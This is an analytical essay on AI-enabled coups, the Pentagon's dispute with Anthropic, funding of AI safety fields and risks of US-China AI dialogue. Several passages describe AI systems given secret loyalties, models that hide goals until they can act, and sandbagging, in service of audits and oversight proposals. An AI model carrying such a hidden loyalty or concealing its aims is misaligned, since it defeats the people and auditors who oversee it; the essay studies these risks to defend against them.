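*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three ways AI could let someone seize a country without the help of many others.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army buys robot soldiers during a period of tension with a rival power. The head of state wants the robots to obey him, the army is in a hurry, and nobody decides whether the robots should put his orders or the law first. When he later gives an unlawful order, they carry it out.

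A chief executive whose staff is mostly obedient AI systems could also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Years later, the company might sell the army a system that passes every security test and then takes part in a coup. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though only as demonstrations.

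A small group could also have exclusive use of the strongest AI. If the group could run millions of copies that were better than human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, it could plan a takeover without hiring anyone who might report the plan. The group might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

All three routes require AI much more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, but the AI need not be misaligned. Better alignment methods could even make a coup easier by producing systems that reliably do what one person wants.

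Misuse safeguards can make exclusive access worse. When a company keeps a dangerous model from the public, its own staff can still use it, possibly without the filters. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous abilities with several organisations that can watch each other. It would give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, much as Glasswing did, but it considers limiting them to one group a serious mistake.

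### Giving more people the power to refuse

Forethought wants AI systems to refuse some orders, as soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Developers would train them to obey the law and to decline to help with a coup, even if the order comes from a president or the developer's chief executive. This is ordinary refusal training with a different list of forbidden requests, but the list is hard to write. After a disputed election, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and a model can't settle the dispute by reading the constitution. Some dangerous steps, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may not be illegal. An army will also soon stop using a system that keeps refusing proper orders.

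Forethought also suggests that no one person should be able to command enough military systems to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officers, and the army could buy its systems from several companies so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems wouldn't affect all of them.

Tests of refusals won't catch a model whose maker trained it to behave well until the right moment. Auditors can look for hidden loyalties directly by examining the model's internal activity, its training data, and the code used to train it. They should preferably come from outside the company, so the company has to show them some of its most valuable secrets. Developers can also make a loyalty harder to insert by dividing the work among separate teams and having more than one person review all the code. They can record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal any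 later change.

Limits on secret internal use are meant to stop the people in charge from using a version of the model without safeguards. A company could log every use, require more than one person's permission, or avoid making such versions at all. Forethought wants companies to tell government officials, legislators from all the major parties, and many of their own employees what their strongest internal models can do. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers. The limits on internal use would slow ordinary work, because researchers retrain models all the time and any retraining can weaken a safeguard.

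Companies can easily adopt and drop their own rules. Laws are harder to pass, but a company's chief executive can't repeal them. Legislators can turn company promises into legal duties and demand answers about secret projects, and courts can stop officials who exceed their powers.

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might be able to remove all of these measures first. Forethought accepts this, but replies that one person acting alone could not remove some of them, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy chance of success. This is reasonable, but the measures would probably deter opportunists more than people who had planned to seize power from the start, and they would have to be in place before AI is strong enough to help with a coup.

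An American administration, Congress and courts could carry out nearly all of these measures without China's agreement. The main exception is preventing a coup in China, because Forethought designed its remedies for democracies and foreigners have little say over who commands Chinese military AI. Rivalry can still undermine the remedies in the United States by giving officials an excuse for haste and secrecy, though it can also restrain those officials.

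### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Forethought considers contracts between companies and governments a particularly promising way to divide power. Anthropic tried something like this with the US Department of Defense. It signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

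The talks failed, and the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label restricts the armed forces' use of Claude and stops defence contractors from freely using it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a national-security risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

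On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile. It also argued that he had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, says the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

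There is a respectable argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that could decide what the army may do would have a worrying amount of power. And no one has shown that the Pentagon wanted Claude in order to seize power at home.

Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are nevertheless among the tools a would-be dictator would most want. If the ruling stands, other companies will know that they could lose far more than one contract by asking for limits on these uses. The Pentagon can also buy from a competitor that doesn't ask. So contract terms look less promising than they did to Forethought in 2025, at least when the government claims national security is at stake.

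Limits set by law would be stronger than limits in a contract. The Pentagon asked for all lawful uses, so if Congress banned the two uses that worried Anthropic, the Pentagon's request would no longer cover them. Elected legislators would set the limits, and no company would have to risk its business to defend them. But passing such a law would be much harder than adding a clause to a contract, and someone would still have to check that the Pentagon obeyed it.

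### Evidence without a coup

There are almost no outcome data on measures against concentration of power. Nobody is known to have attempted a coup with advanced AI, so researchers can't test how well audits or a divided chain of command prevent one in practice. Evidence about misuse safeguards is also incomplete, but researchers can at least time how long a jailbreak takes or count patches. A funder has to judge work against concentration of power mostly by argument, and an estimate of d_i could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

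Exercises could supply some of the missing evidence. One team could train secret loyalties into several models, leave others unaltered, and ask auditors to identify the altered ones. This would measure how many loyalties the auditors found and how many models they wrongly flagged. AISI has already run a similar exercise with ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Success with planted loyalties would be encouraging, but a company far ahead of its auditors might hide a loyalty much better than the team in the exercise did.

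Companies could also run drills in which a trusted employee, acting as a corrupt chief executive, tries to get an unlogged copy of the strongest model without its safeguards. The company would record how far the employee got and how long it took anyone to notice. Forethought recommends such tests. If outsiders ran the same drill at several companies every year, they could track whether security against insiders was improving, much as AISI tracks safeguards by the hours it takes to find a jailbreak.

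Refusals are the easiest part to measure. Testers could give models clearly unlawful orders, lawful ones and hard cases, and count how often they wrongly obey or wrongly refuse, as SecureBio does for biology. Legislators could ask each company what its strongest unreleased model can do and record how long the company takes to give a usable answer.

Researchers could also compare successful coups with those that failed because soldiers or officials refused to cooperate, to see whether divided command made refusal more likely. This historical evidence would be weaker, because past plotters had to persuade people to cooperate, while future plotters may be able to use AI systems instead.

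## Who already works on each problem, and with how much money

A grant usually adds less when more people already do the work it would fund. Many people work on great-power peace, but very few work on AI risk between the United States and China. A funder can therefore make the same project look redundant or badly needed by choosing which field to count it in.

### 13,000 people or a few dozen

The best-known estimate of how many people work on great-power war is a rough one from 80,000 Hours. In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours assumes that the US government employs about 250,000 people on issues broadly related to great-power war, and that 5% of their effort goes to the specific problems the profile covers, such as managing crises and controlling nuclear weapons. That is the equivalent of 12,500 people. It adds 500 for work outside government, which is 5% of an assumed 10,000 international-relations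 specialists at universities and think tanks. The total is about 13,000, and including people in other countries could double or triple it. The profile compares this with an older estimate of about 400 people working on existential risks from AI, or one for every 33 working on great-power war.

Nearly all of the 13,000 comes from multiplying a guessed number of officials by a guessed percentage. If the percentage were 1%, the total would be 2,600.

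The figure of 400 is out of date. By September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations concerned with AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. This is also a rough estimate, based mostly on the organisations' websites. It misses many Chinese groups and university researchers who work on safety without using the label, and it includes some people at broad institutes who mostly study other things. Using a wider definition, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. The ratio of 33 to one falls to 12 to one with 1,100 people, and to about four to one if "a few thousand" means 3,000.

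Few of the 13,000 deal with AI, so none of these ratios describes US-China work on AI risk. The Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, had about eight staff in 2025, as did Concordia AI in Beijing. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue brings together nearly 40 experts, but they have other jobs. If each gave it three weeks a year, their time would equal two to three full-time posts. Even with the other dialogues and a few think-tank researchers, the field probably has between a few dozen and 100 full-time workers.

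Whom to count as already working on the problem depends on what the funder hopes to gain. A funder who wants a protocol for AI incidents can fairly say that only a few dozen people do that kind of work. One who expects a dialogue to ease the whole rivalry, including disputes over Taiwan and tariffs, has to count everyone already working on those disputes. Combining the large benefit of easing the whole rivalry with the small headcount of AI dialogues is a mistake. If disputes about AI made up a fifth of the attainable fall in rivalry, settling them all would give a q of only 0.2.

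A practical rule is to count only the people whose work could make the grant unnecessary. An outsider's incident protocol is less useful if a Treasury official is already drafting one, even if nobody else in Washington is working on it. An American diplomat who handles soybean exports doesn't count, because that work has no effect on the protocol's usefulness. The same rule applies to direct work, where hundreds of people work on alignment but far fewer study whether a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test.

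### The figures for each field

There are few publicly recorded grants for US-China dialogues on AI, and the sums are small. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues. Good Ventures, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum totalling $1,167,513. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended both.

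Alignment gets far more money than work on easing great-power rivalry. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

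Far fewer people work against concentration of power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on the risk of this from AI, and even fewer full-time. A post with the same title on the discussion site LessWrong names only Forethought, Formation Research and the author's own group, EuroSafeAI.

One donor's recommended grants illustrate the difference in scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn. These include $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which offers screening for DNA orders, $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a third of it conditional on other donors also giving, and $103,000 for Forethought.

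The clearest sign of new money for verification is a pledge reported in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the grant-making platform Manifund. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund. The fund's interests include verification, international agreements and power concentration, but also cyberattacks and biological weapons.

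| Field | People | Money per year | Source and date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track-two AI dialogues | About 16 at two organisations; total is a gap | $300,000 from one funder for one series; total is a gap | Staff estimates, September 2025; Packard Foundation, 2025 | Leaves out Brookings–Tsinghua, other dialogues and costs paid by Chinese hosts |
| Verification research | Gap | Gap; an unknown part of one fund's €7–17 million | Manifund, November 2026 | The fund covers many other subjects |
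| Alignment | About 600 | $351 million from one funder in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Staff estimates, September 2025; Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | People: includes some misuse research, misses many company staff. Money: includes security and training |
| Misuse safeguards | Gap; some are among the 600 | $65 million from one funder in 2025, for biosecurity only | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Includes biosecurity unrelated to AI; leaves out defences against hacking |
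| Work against concentration of power | A few dozen, fewer full-time | $103,000 from one donor to one group; total is a gap | 80,000 Hours, undated; Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Hard to separate from general work on democracy |

A blank in the table means the figure is missing, not zero. Adding up grants by subject won't reliably supply the missing figures. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of $3.5 billion in AI safety funding, relies mostly on AI to label what each grant is for, and its compilers guess the totals for funders that don't report their donations.

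The differences are large enough to matter, even with the gaps. Another $1 million would nearly equal the two grants that Good Ventures lists for the Safe AI Forum. The same amount would add 0.3% to what Coefficient Giving alone spent on technical safety and related work in 2025, and at most 0.1% to what it expects to spend in 2026.

### New money, too few people to spend it

Manifund's estimates for individual funders add up to about $570 million of AI safety grants in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure counts some money twice and includes plans that may slip. For example, $250 million of it is from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November hadn't published a list of the AI grants it described in June. Spending has still clearly risen a lot, mostly because of Coefficient Giving, which committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as it committed in all of 2025. Its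 largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is 137 times as large as the two Safe AI Forum grants together.

If each doubling of a budget solves about the same amount of a problem, tripling the budget cuts the value of the next dollar to a third. On that basis, d_i for alignment has fallen sharply since 2025, and funders who still think of the field as 400 people short of money are using outdated estimates.

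The fall may be even steeper for small donors, because money is no longer what the field most lacks. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage. But its account fits the organisation's other decisions, such as its September call for founders of new AI safety groups, with grants that can exceed $200 million. A small donor should therefore look for projects that the largest funder has missed or can't support. Someone choosing a career might do more good by finding such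 projects or starting one.

Some new money is also going to international work. The Astralis Foundation, whose interests include AI safety cooperation in Asia, particularly China, planned to raise its total for 2026 to about $100 million. It also funds work in Europe and doesn't publish how much goes to each region. If a tenth went to US-China dialogues, that would be $10 million, more than 30 times Packard's 2025 grant. One funder's decision can end the neglect of a field this small, so anyone planning to support a dialogue has reason to ask Astralis first.

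The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy, decided in the early 2020s to leave the field. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, still runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. MacArthur's exit matters for AI because most people who have worked on inspections and hotlines learned the subject through nuclear weapons work. A funder of AI verification may be able to hire some of them now, but fewer will be left in ten years if nobody pays to train successors.

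### Customers, governments or neither

The table leaves out most of what AI companies spend on their own models. The 600 technical researchers include only about 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. In November 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, so the estimate for that company is now too low. If the leading companies now employed 1,000 people on alignment and safeguards (an invented figure), the technical field would have about 1,500 people instead of 600.

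Those extra people would mostly add to the work on faults that customers notice, leaving outsiders more room to look for hidden aims. Companies have paid for some independent research, but not much. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which leading developers back, began in 2023 with a little over $10 million and is now spending what remains. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

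Companies fund misuse safeguards for their paying users, and governments fund institutes such as AISI to test models. But volunteers who maintain free software often work without paying customers or government funding, and some DNA screening depends on donations.

The Treasury leads the AI talks with a small staff, and most American diplomats never work on AI. Counting all official diplomacy therefore makes easing rivalry look misleadingly well staffed. The State Department alone has about 13,000 Foreign Service members, coincidentally the same as the total in the rough count. More private money is a poor substitute for officials, because a foundation can't give anyone authority to negotiate.

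Track-two dialogues have no customers, and on the American side they depend on private foundations. Yaqi Li argues in China Focus that this private funding helped them survive the second Trump administration. Climate cooperation, which had relied on presidents, shrank when Trump withdrew his support during his first term. Li also thinks private funding keeps the dialogues at a distance from policymakers, because officials in Washington listen more to think tanks funded by government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. The Chinese institutes in the same network are closer to their government, so the two sides of a dialogue may have very different access to officials.

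Verification research has no commercial market yet, though a government that wants to catch chip smugglers might pay for some of the same tools. Work against concentration of power has the weakest natural support, because a president or chief executive has little reason to fund limits on their own control. A company will pay to protect its model from theft, however, and those protections may also hinder a corrupt insider.

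### Why a small field may stay small

Headcounts don't account for differences in experience or contacts. For example, they give Jade Leung the same weight as a graduate student who has never met an official. Leung moved from GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, to become chief technology officer of AISI, and Li thinks she took ideas and contacts from international research with her.

Dialogues are also limited in how much money they can use because few Chinese experts have strong links to the leadership. Doubling a convenor's budget may pay for more meetings with the same people, who are already busy.

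A field can also be small because experienced funders have looked at it and found little to do. Coefficient Giving is familiar with the Safe AI Forum and has funded it, but the known grants are less than 1% of what it gave Resolution. The forum may not have needed more, or the funder may have thought more talks would achieve little, or it may have worried about how funding talks with China would look in Washington. The first two explanations would count against another large grant, but the third would mean that a donor less concerned about appearances could still help.

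This worry is weaker for work against concentration of power, which few people have tried yet. So 80,000 Hours can't tell how tractable the problem is, but it considers audits for hidden loyalties and better internal security promising. It still advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could backfire.

A funder can check whether a lack of money is keeping the field small by asking what happened to the last few good proposals. If an organizer had the right officials ready to attend but cancelled because the meeting was $200,000 short, money was the obstacle. If the meeting was funded and the officials stayed away, another $200,000 probably won't bring them.

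## Whether easing rivalry could do harm

A dialogue between two rival governments could do harm if they learn something that makes them race harder or agree on something that makes them careless. That would be worse than wasting a funder's money on a dialogue that the right officials skip, and the grant would do net harm however few other people fund such work. 80,000 Hours gives this risk as a reason for caution about work on great-power conflict in general. Researchers disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomacy calm rivals. Some think large nuclear arsenals made big wars rarer but small ones more common, because leaders expected the small ones to stay small.

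### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Most talks are meant to give each side better information about the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which better information can do harm. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

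Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the maximum capability is 2, and enmity is 1. If each team knows only its own capability, each does best to set safety at half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival could score 1.2 by dropping every precaution. To avoid falling behind, it can set safety no higher than 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%.

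Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the risk. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the stronger team sees that it can't lose and takes full precautions, whereas it would have run a 10% risk if it had known only its own capability. But averaged over all possible pairs, the risk of disaster is 42% when teams know both capabilities and 33% when they know only their own. It is zero when they know neither, because cutting corners then isn't worth the extra danger.

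In the same model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, which supports easing rivalry. By its formulas, cutting enmity by about a quarter would cancel the harm from full disclosure in this example, and halving it would bring the risk under full disclosure down to 23%. Disclosure can also reduce the risk, as it does from 56% to 42% when enmity is 0.5 and maximum capability is 1. Dialogue is therefore worrying when it reveals how close the race is without making either side less afraid of losing.

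Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a number for "decisiveness", which measures how reliably a small lead wins the race. In their main example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. At 6, a team ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95%. Two teams that discover they are level gain little by cutting corners when luck matters more than this, but both become reckless when it matters less.

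Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the US government could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on building it.

They also offer cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that rush, because the gap was large. The Sputnik launch, by contrast, revealed a close race, and the American satellite programme sped up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since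 the United States had other reasons to want missiles and satellites.

American and Chinese AI are months apart, so the race looks close. If both governments also come to believe that a small lead will decide it, sharing information about their capabilities could be dangerous. The effect may be modest, because each side can already test the models that the other releases. Talks would reveal the most new information about unreleased models and future training runs, so among confidence-building measures, this objection applies most strongly to advance notice of training runs.

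### Giving up a lead

The argument that easing rivalry could do harm is that an American company well ahead of its Chinese competitors can stop to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken, so anything that shrinks the American lead leaves less time for safety. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes a future in which Washington has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. Anthropic thinks engaging China on safety is most likely to succeed in that future. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* calls computing power almost certainly the largest American advantage, and quotes a Tencent executive who described the shortage of it in May 2025 as his "most severe problem". If Washington exchanged chips for a promise to be careful, it would give up some of that advantage and might not be able to check whether the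 promise was kept.

According to Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby would scrap the chip controls in return for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that the controls can't stop China from building powerful AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread. That is a reason to trade the controls soon, before they lose their value, but it also gives Beijing less reason to make concessions for them.

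AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* concedes that US controls on chip sales have slowed China but thinks they only delay its catching up. A delay could still be worth a lot if the most dangerous period is close. In an article discussed in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman make the policy depend on whether superintelligence is within reach. If it is, they would tighten controls as far as Washington can enforce them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the United States sells chips but keeps more total computing power than China.

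A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. Ordinary testing needs very little of that time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the tests under discussion would cost a developer about $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a model such as GPT-6. People at the companies said, however, that the main burden was complexity and staff. The lead matters more for long delays, and the longest delay an American company has announced is six weeks.

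Suppose a chip deal would cut the American lead from seven months to four, and that China's promise, if kept, would give both countries an extra year for safety work. Even if American companies would have spent all three lost months on safety, the deal gains time on average if China is more than 25% likely to keep its promise. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the disagreement about chips is mostly about whether China's compliance can be verified.

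Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind may also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind gives up, but one that is close behind and very hostile takes risks that it wouldn't take if it were level. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that a level race is the most dangerous, because the teams in their model can't wait and learn. Neither model is realistic enough to base chip policy on, but together they undermine the assumption that a bigger lead is always safer.

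Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a possible trade in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again, so both have a reason to keep the bargain, sometimes even when neither can monitor the other perfectly. A single large transfer doesn't work, because the laggard can take it and continue the dangerous research. When the prize for winning is high, the bargain holds only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

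Nobody can take back chips once they are shipped. Renting out computing power would be safer, because the owner could cut off a customer that broke the agreement. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, as about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. But a nuclear power station is fairly easy to tell from a bomb, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or one used to attack hospitals.

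### If only the careful side holds back

Clare's work on great-power war raises the possibility that reducing tension could harm the long-term future. If the rise of fascism in the 1930s was inevitable, more military spending by Britain and the United States was probably good for the long-term future, even if it made war more likely. Similarly, if a government that cares more about the long term than its rival does restrains itself to reduce tension, it might help the rival win a later war and impose its rule permanently.

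The objection hardly matters in Clare's model, because he thinks a permanent takeover after a war is so unlikely that the danger from new weapons far outweighs it. He accepts that the conclusion would change if a takeover became more likely, and AI that could replace soldiers and police might make one more likely. However, the objection applies mainly to restraint by one side, since a hotline or a shared test for dangerous models leaves both countries as strong as before.

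It is also hard to say which side is more careful, and staying in the race may make the more careful country less careful even if it keeps that country ahead. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies fear a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy in the model still chooses less safety when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy.

### Two governments against everyone else

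Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, because fewer competitors usually means less risk. A joint American and Chinese project would be the largest such merger. It might help alignment a great deal but also concentrate power dangerously, since nobody outside the project could match it. Their model can't capture this danger, because it counts any working AI as a success, whatever its owners do with it.

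A less ambitious agreement could also entrench both governments. If they agreed to license large training runs and to tell each other about unlicensed ones, each would have a reason to watch its own engineers and little interest in objecting to how the other treated its engineers. Other countries would have to accept rules they didn't write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and all five still have their weapons more than half a century later.

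While the American and Chinese governments remain rivals, each has a motive to expose the other's abuses and to help people whom the other shuts out. For example, a journalist or a small country that American companies refuse to serve can already download a Chinese open-weight model. An agreement to restrict such models would remove that option.

But rivalry is an unreliable protection against concentrated power, since it also gives both governments an excuse for secrecy. Even if easing it made concentrated power somewhat more likely, the overall effect needn't be negative. In the earlier invented example, in which easing rivalry halved the risks from misalignment and misuse, the risk from concentrated power would have to more than double before the total rose. Nothing that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 gives either government new powers over its citizens. Strict limits on chips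 and research would bring that danger, so courts and legislatures would need to be able to check how officials enforced them.

### Comfort from an empty promise

In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on each government's "intent" and neither trusted the other to judge that. Governments can also use talks to look responsible or to put off binding rules.

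Such a promise does harm when someone relies on it. Legislators might drop a bill on safety testing because a treaty seems to cover the subject. An officer who expects warnings through the new incident channel might take silence as proof that China is not causing a power grid to fail. Once one warning has come through, the officer might instead take silence during the next failure as proof of an attack.

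Kimmel accepts most of the hawks' complaints but thinks both countries still want to reduce some of the same dangers. Kimmel would start with subjects such as keeping chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, leave export controls to the economic talks, and have Washington prepare its own defences where agreement is impossible. There is little sign so far that talks have made anyone in Washington complacent. The US government tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

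### The case against racing

These objections treat continued racing as a tolerable alternative to easing rivalry. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, July 2025) argues that racing is not tolerable, even for the winner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. People who favour racing think AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

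Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that view and change the payoffs in three steps. Each payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one country.

| Outcome | View of those who favour racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
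| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change reflects dangers such as misalignment and preventive war. Racing also makes safety research less useful, since learning that a model is unsafe helps little if nobody will stop building it. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. The second change reflects doubts that the winner would dominate. A rival only slightly behind might be able to resist, steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre. The last change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a "stag hunt", in which each country prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so.

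The conclusion depends heavily on that last change. In the third column, racing still does better than holding back unless the rival is certain to hold back. In the final column, if p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country can expect 5p from holding back and 1 + 2p from racing, so holding back is better once p exceeds one third. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, p would have to exceed two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but these determine how much a country must trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice.

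They argue, plausibly, that each country can influence p, because racing would convince the other that it has to race too. But they don't estimate how likely cooperation is or say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. An American official who puts p at 10% could accept every payoff in the final column and still choose to race. A dialogue that persuaded only one government to trust the other would be harmful, because it would lead to the outcome worth 0.

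Verification could greatly reduce the trust each side needs. If a country could detect cheating early enough to join the race on equal terms, holding back alone would be worth 1 instead of 0, and restraint would be the better choice at any p above zero. Inspectors can't yet detect cheating on AI that early, beyond spotting very large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for punishing a country that cheats. Their paper makes a good case for trying to cooperate, but a much weaker one for holding back before the other side can show that it is doing the same.

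### Safety work can backfire too

Direct work can go wrong in a similar way. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Trager, Dafoe and three co-authors in which AI companies trade safety against performance. When researchers make AI safer at each level of performance, companies can use the improvement to reduce risk or to build something more powerful at the same risk. Similarly, drivers may respond to seat belts by driving faster, though this usually cancels only part of the benefit. AI companies may cancel more of the safety benefit because they also have competitors to beat.

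Suppose a new alignment method would cut the risk from a planned model from 10% to 5%. The company, reassured, builds a more powerful model with a risk of 8%. Competition has then erased three fifths of the gain, so h_i, the lost share in the inequality, is 0.6. If the new model's risk were 11%, the method would have increased the risk overall. Modeling Cooperation notes that such a net increase requires quite restrictive assumptions and is very unlikely in practice.

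The loss is smallest for companies that already build the most powerful system they can, because they cannot go any faster. More cautious companies can take extra risks, so they may lose more of a small improvement, though a very large one still helps. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the same pattern among states. When enmity is high, they already deploy the riskiest version, and safety research is more likely to reduce the total danger. A modest safety gain may tempt them to deploy a system they would otherwise have avoided when enmity is lower.

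Better relations may therefore not always make direct work more effective. A calmer world starts out safer, but it may lose a larger share of the safety gained from each small technical improvement unless rules stop developers from using the improvement to move faster. These results come from models, and nobody has measured the effect in AI companies. They justify somewhat lowering the expected benefit of alignment research, but probably not concluding that it does more harm than good.

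### Making harm less likely

The safest things for the two countries to share are methods that make the other side's AI less dangerous without making it much more capable. Examples are tests for whether agents leave their sandbox, ways to monitor agents, and accounts of past incidents. Participants should withhold training techniques, the abilities of unreleased models and the timing of future training runs. The line isn't always clear, since an agent that cheats less is also a better product, and a detailed test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon could itself help someone build one. A convenor therefore needs someone who understands the technology to check the material before each meeting.

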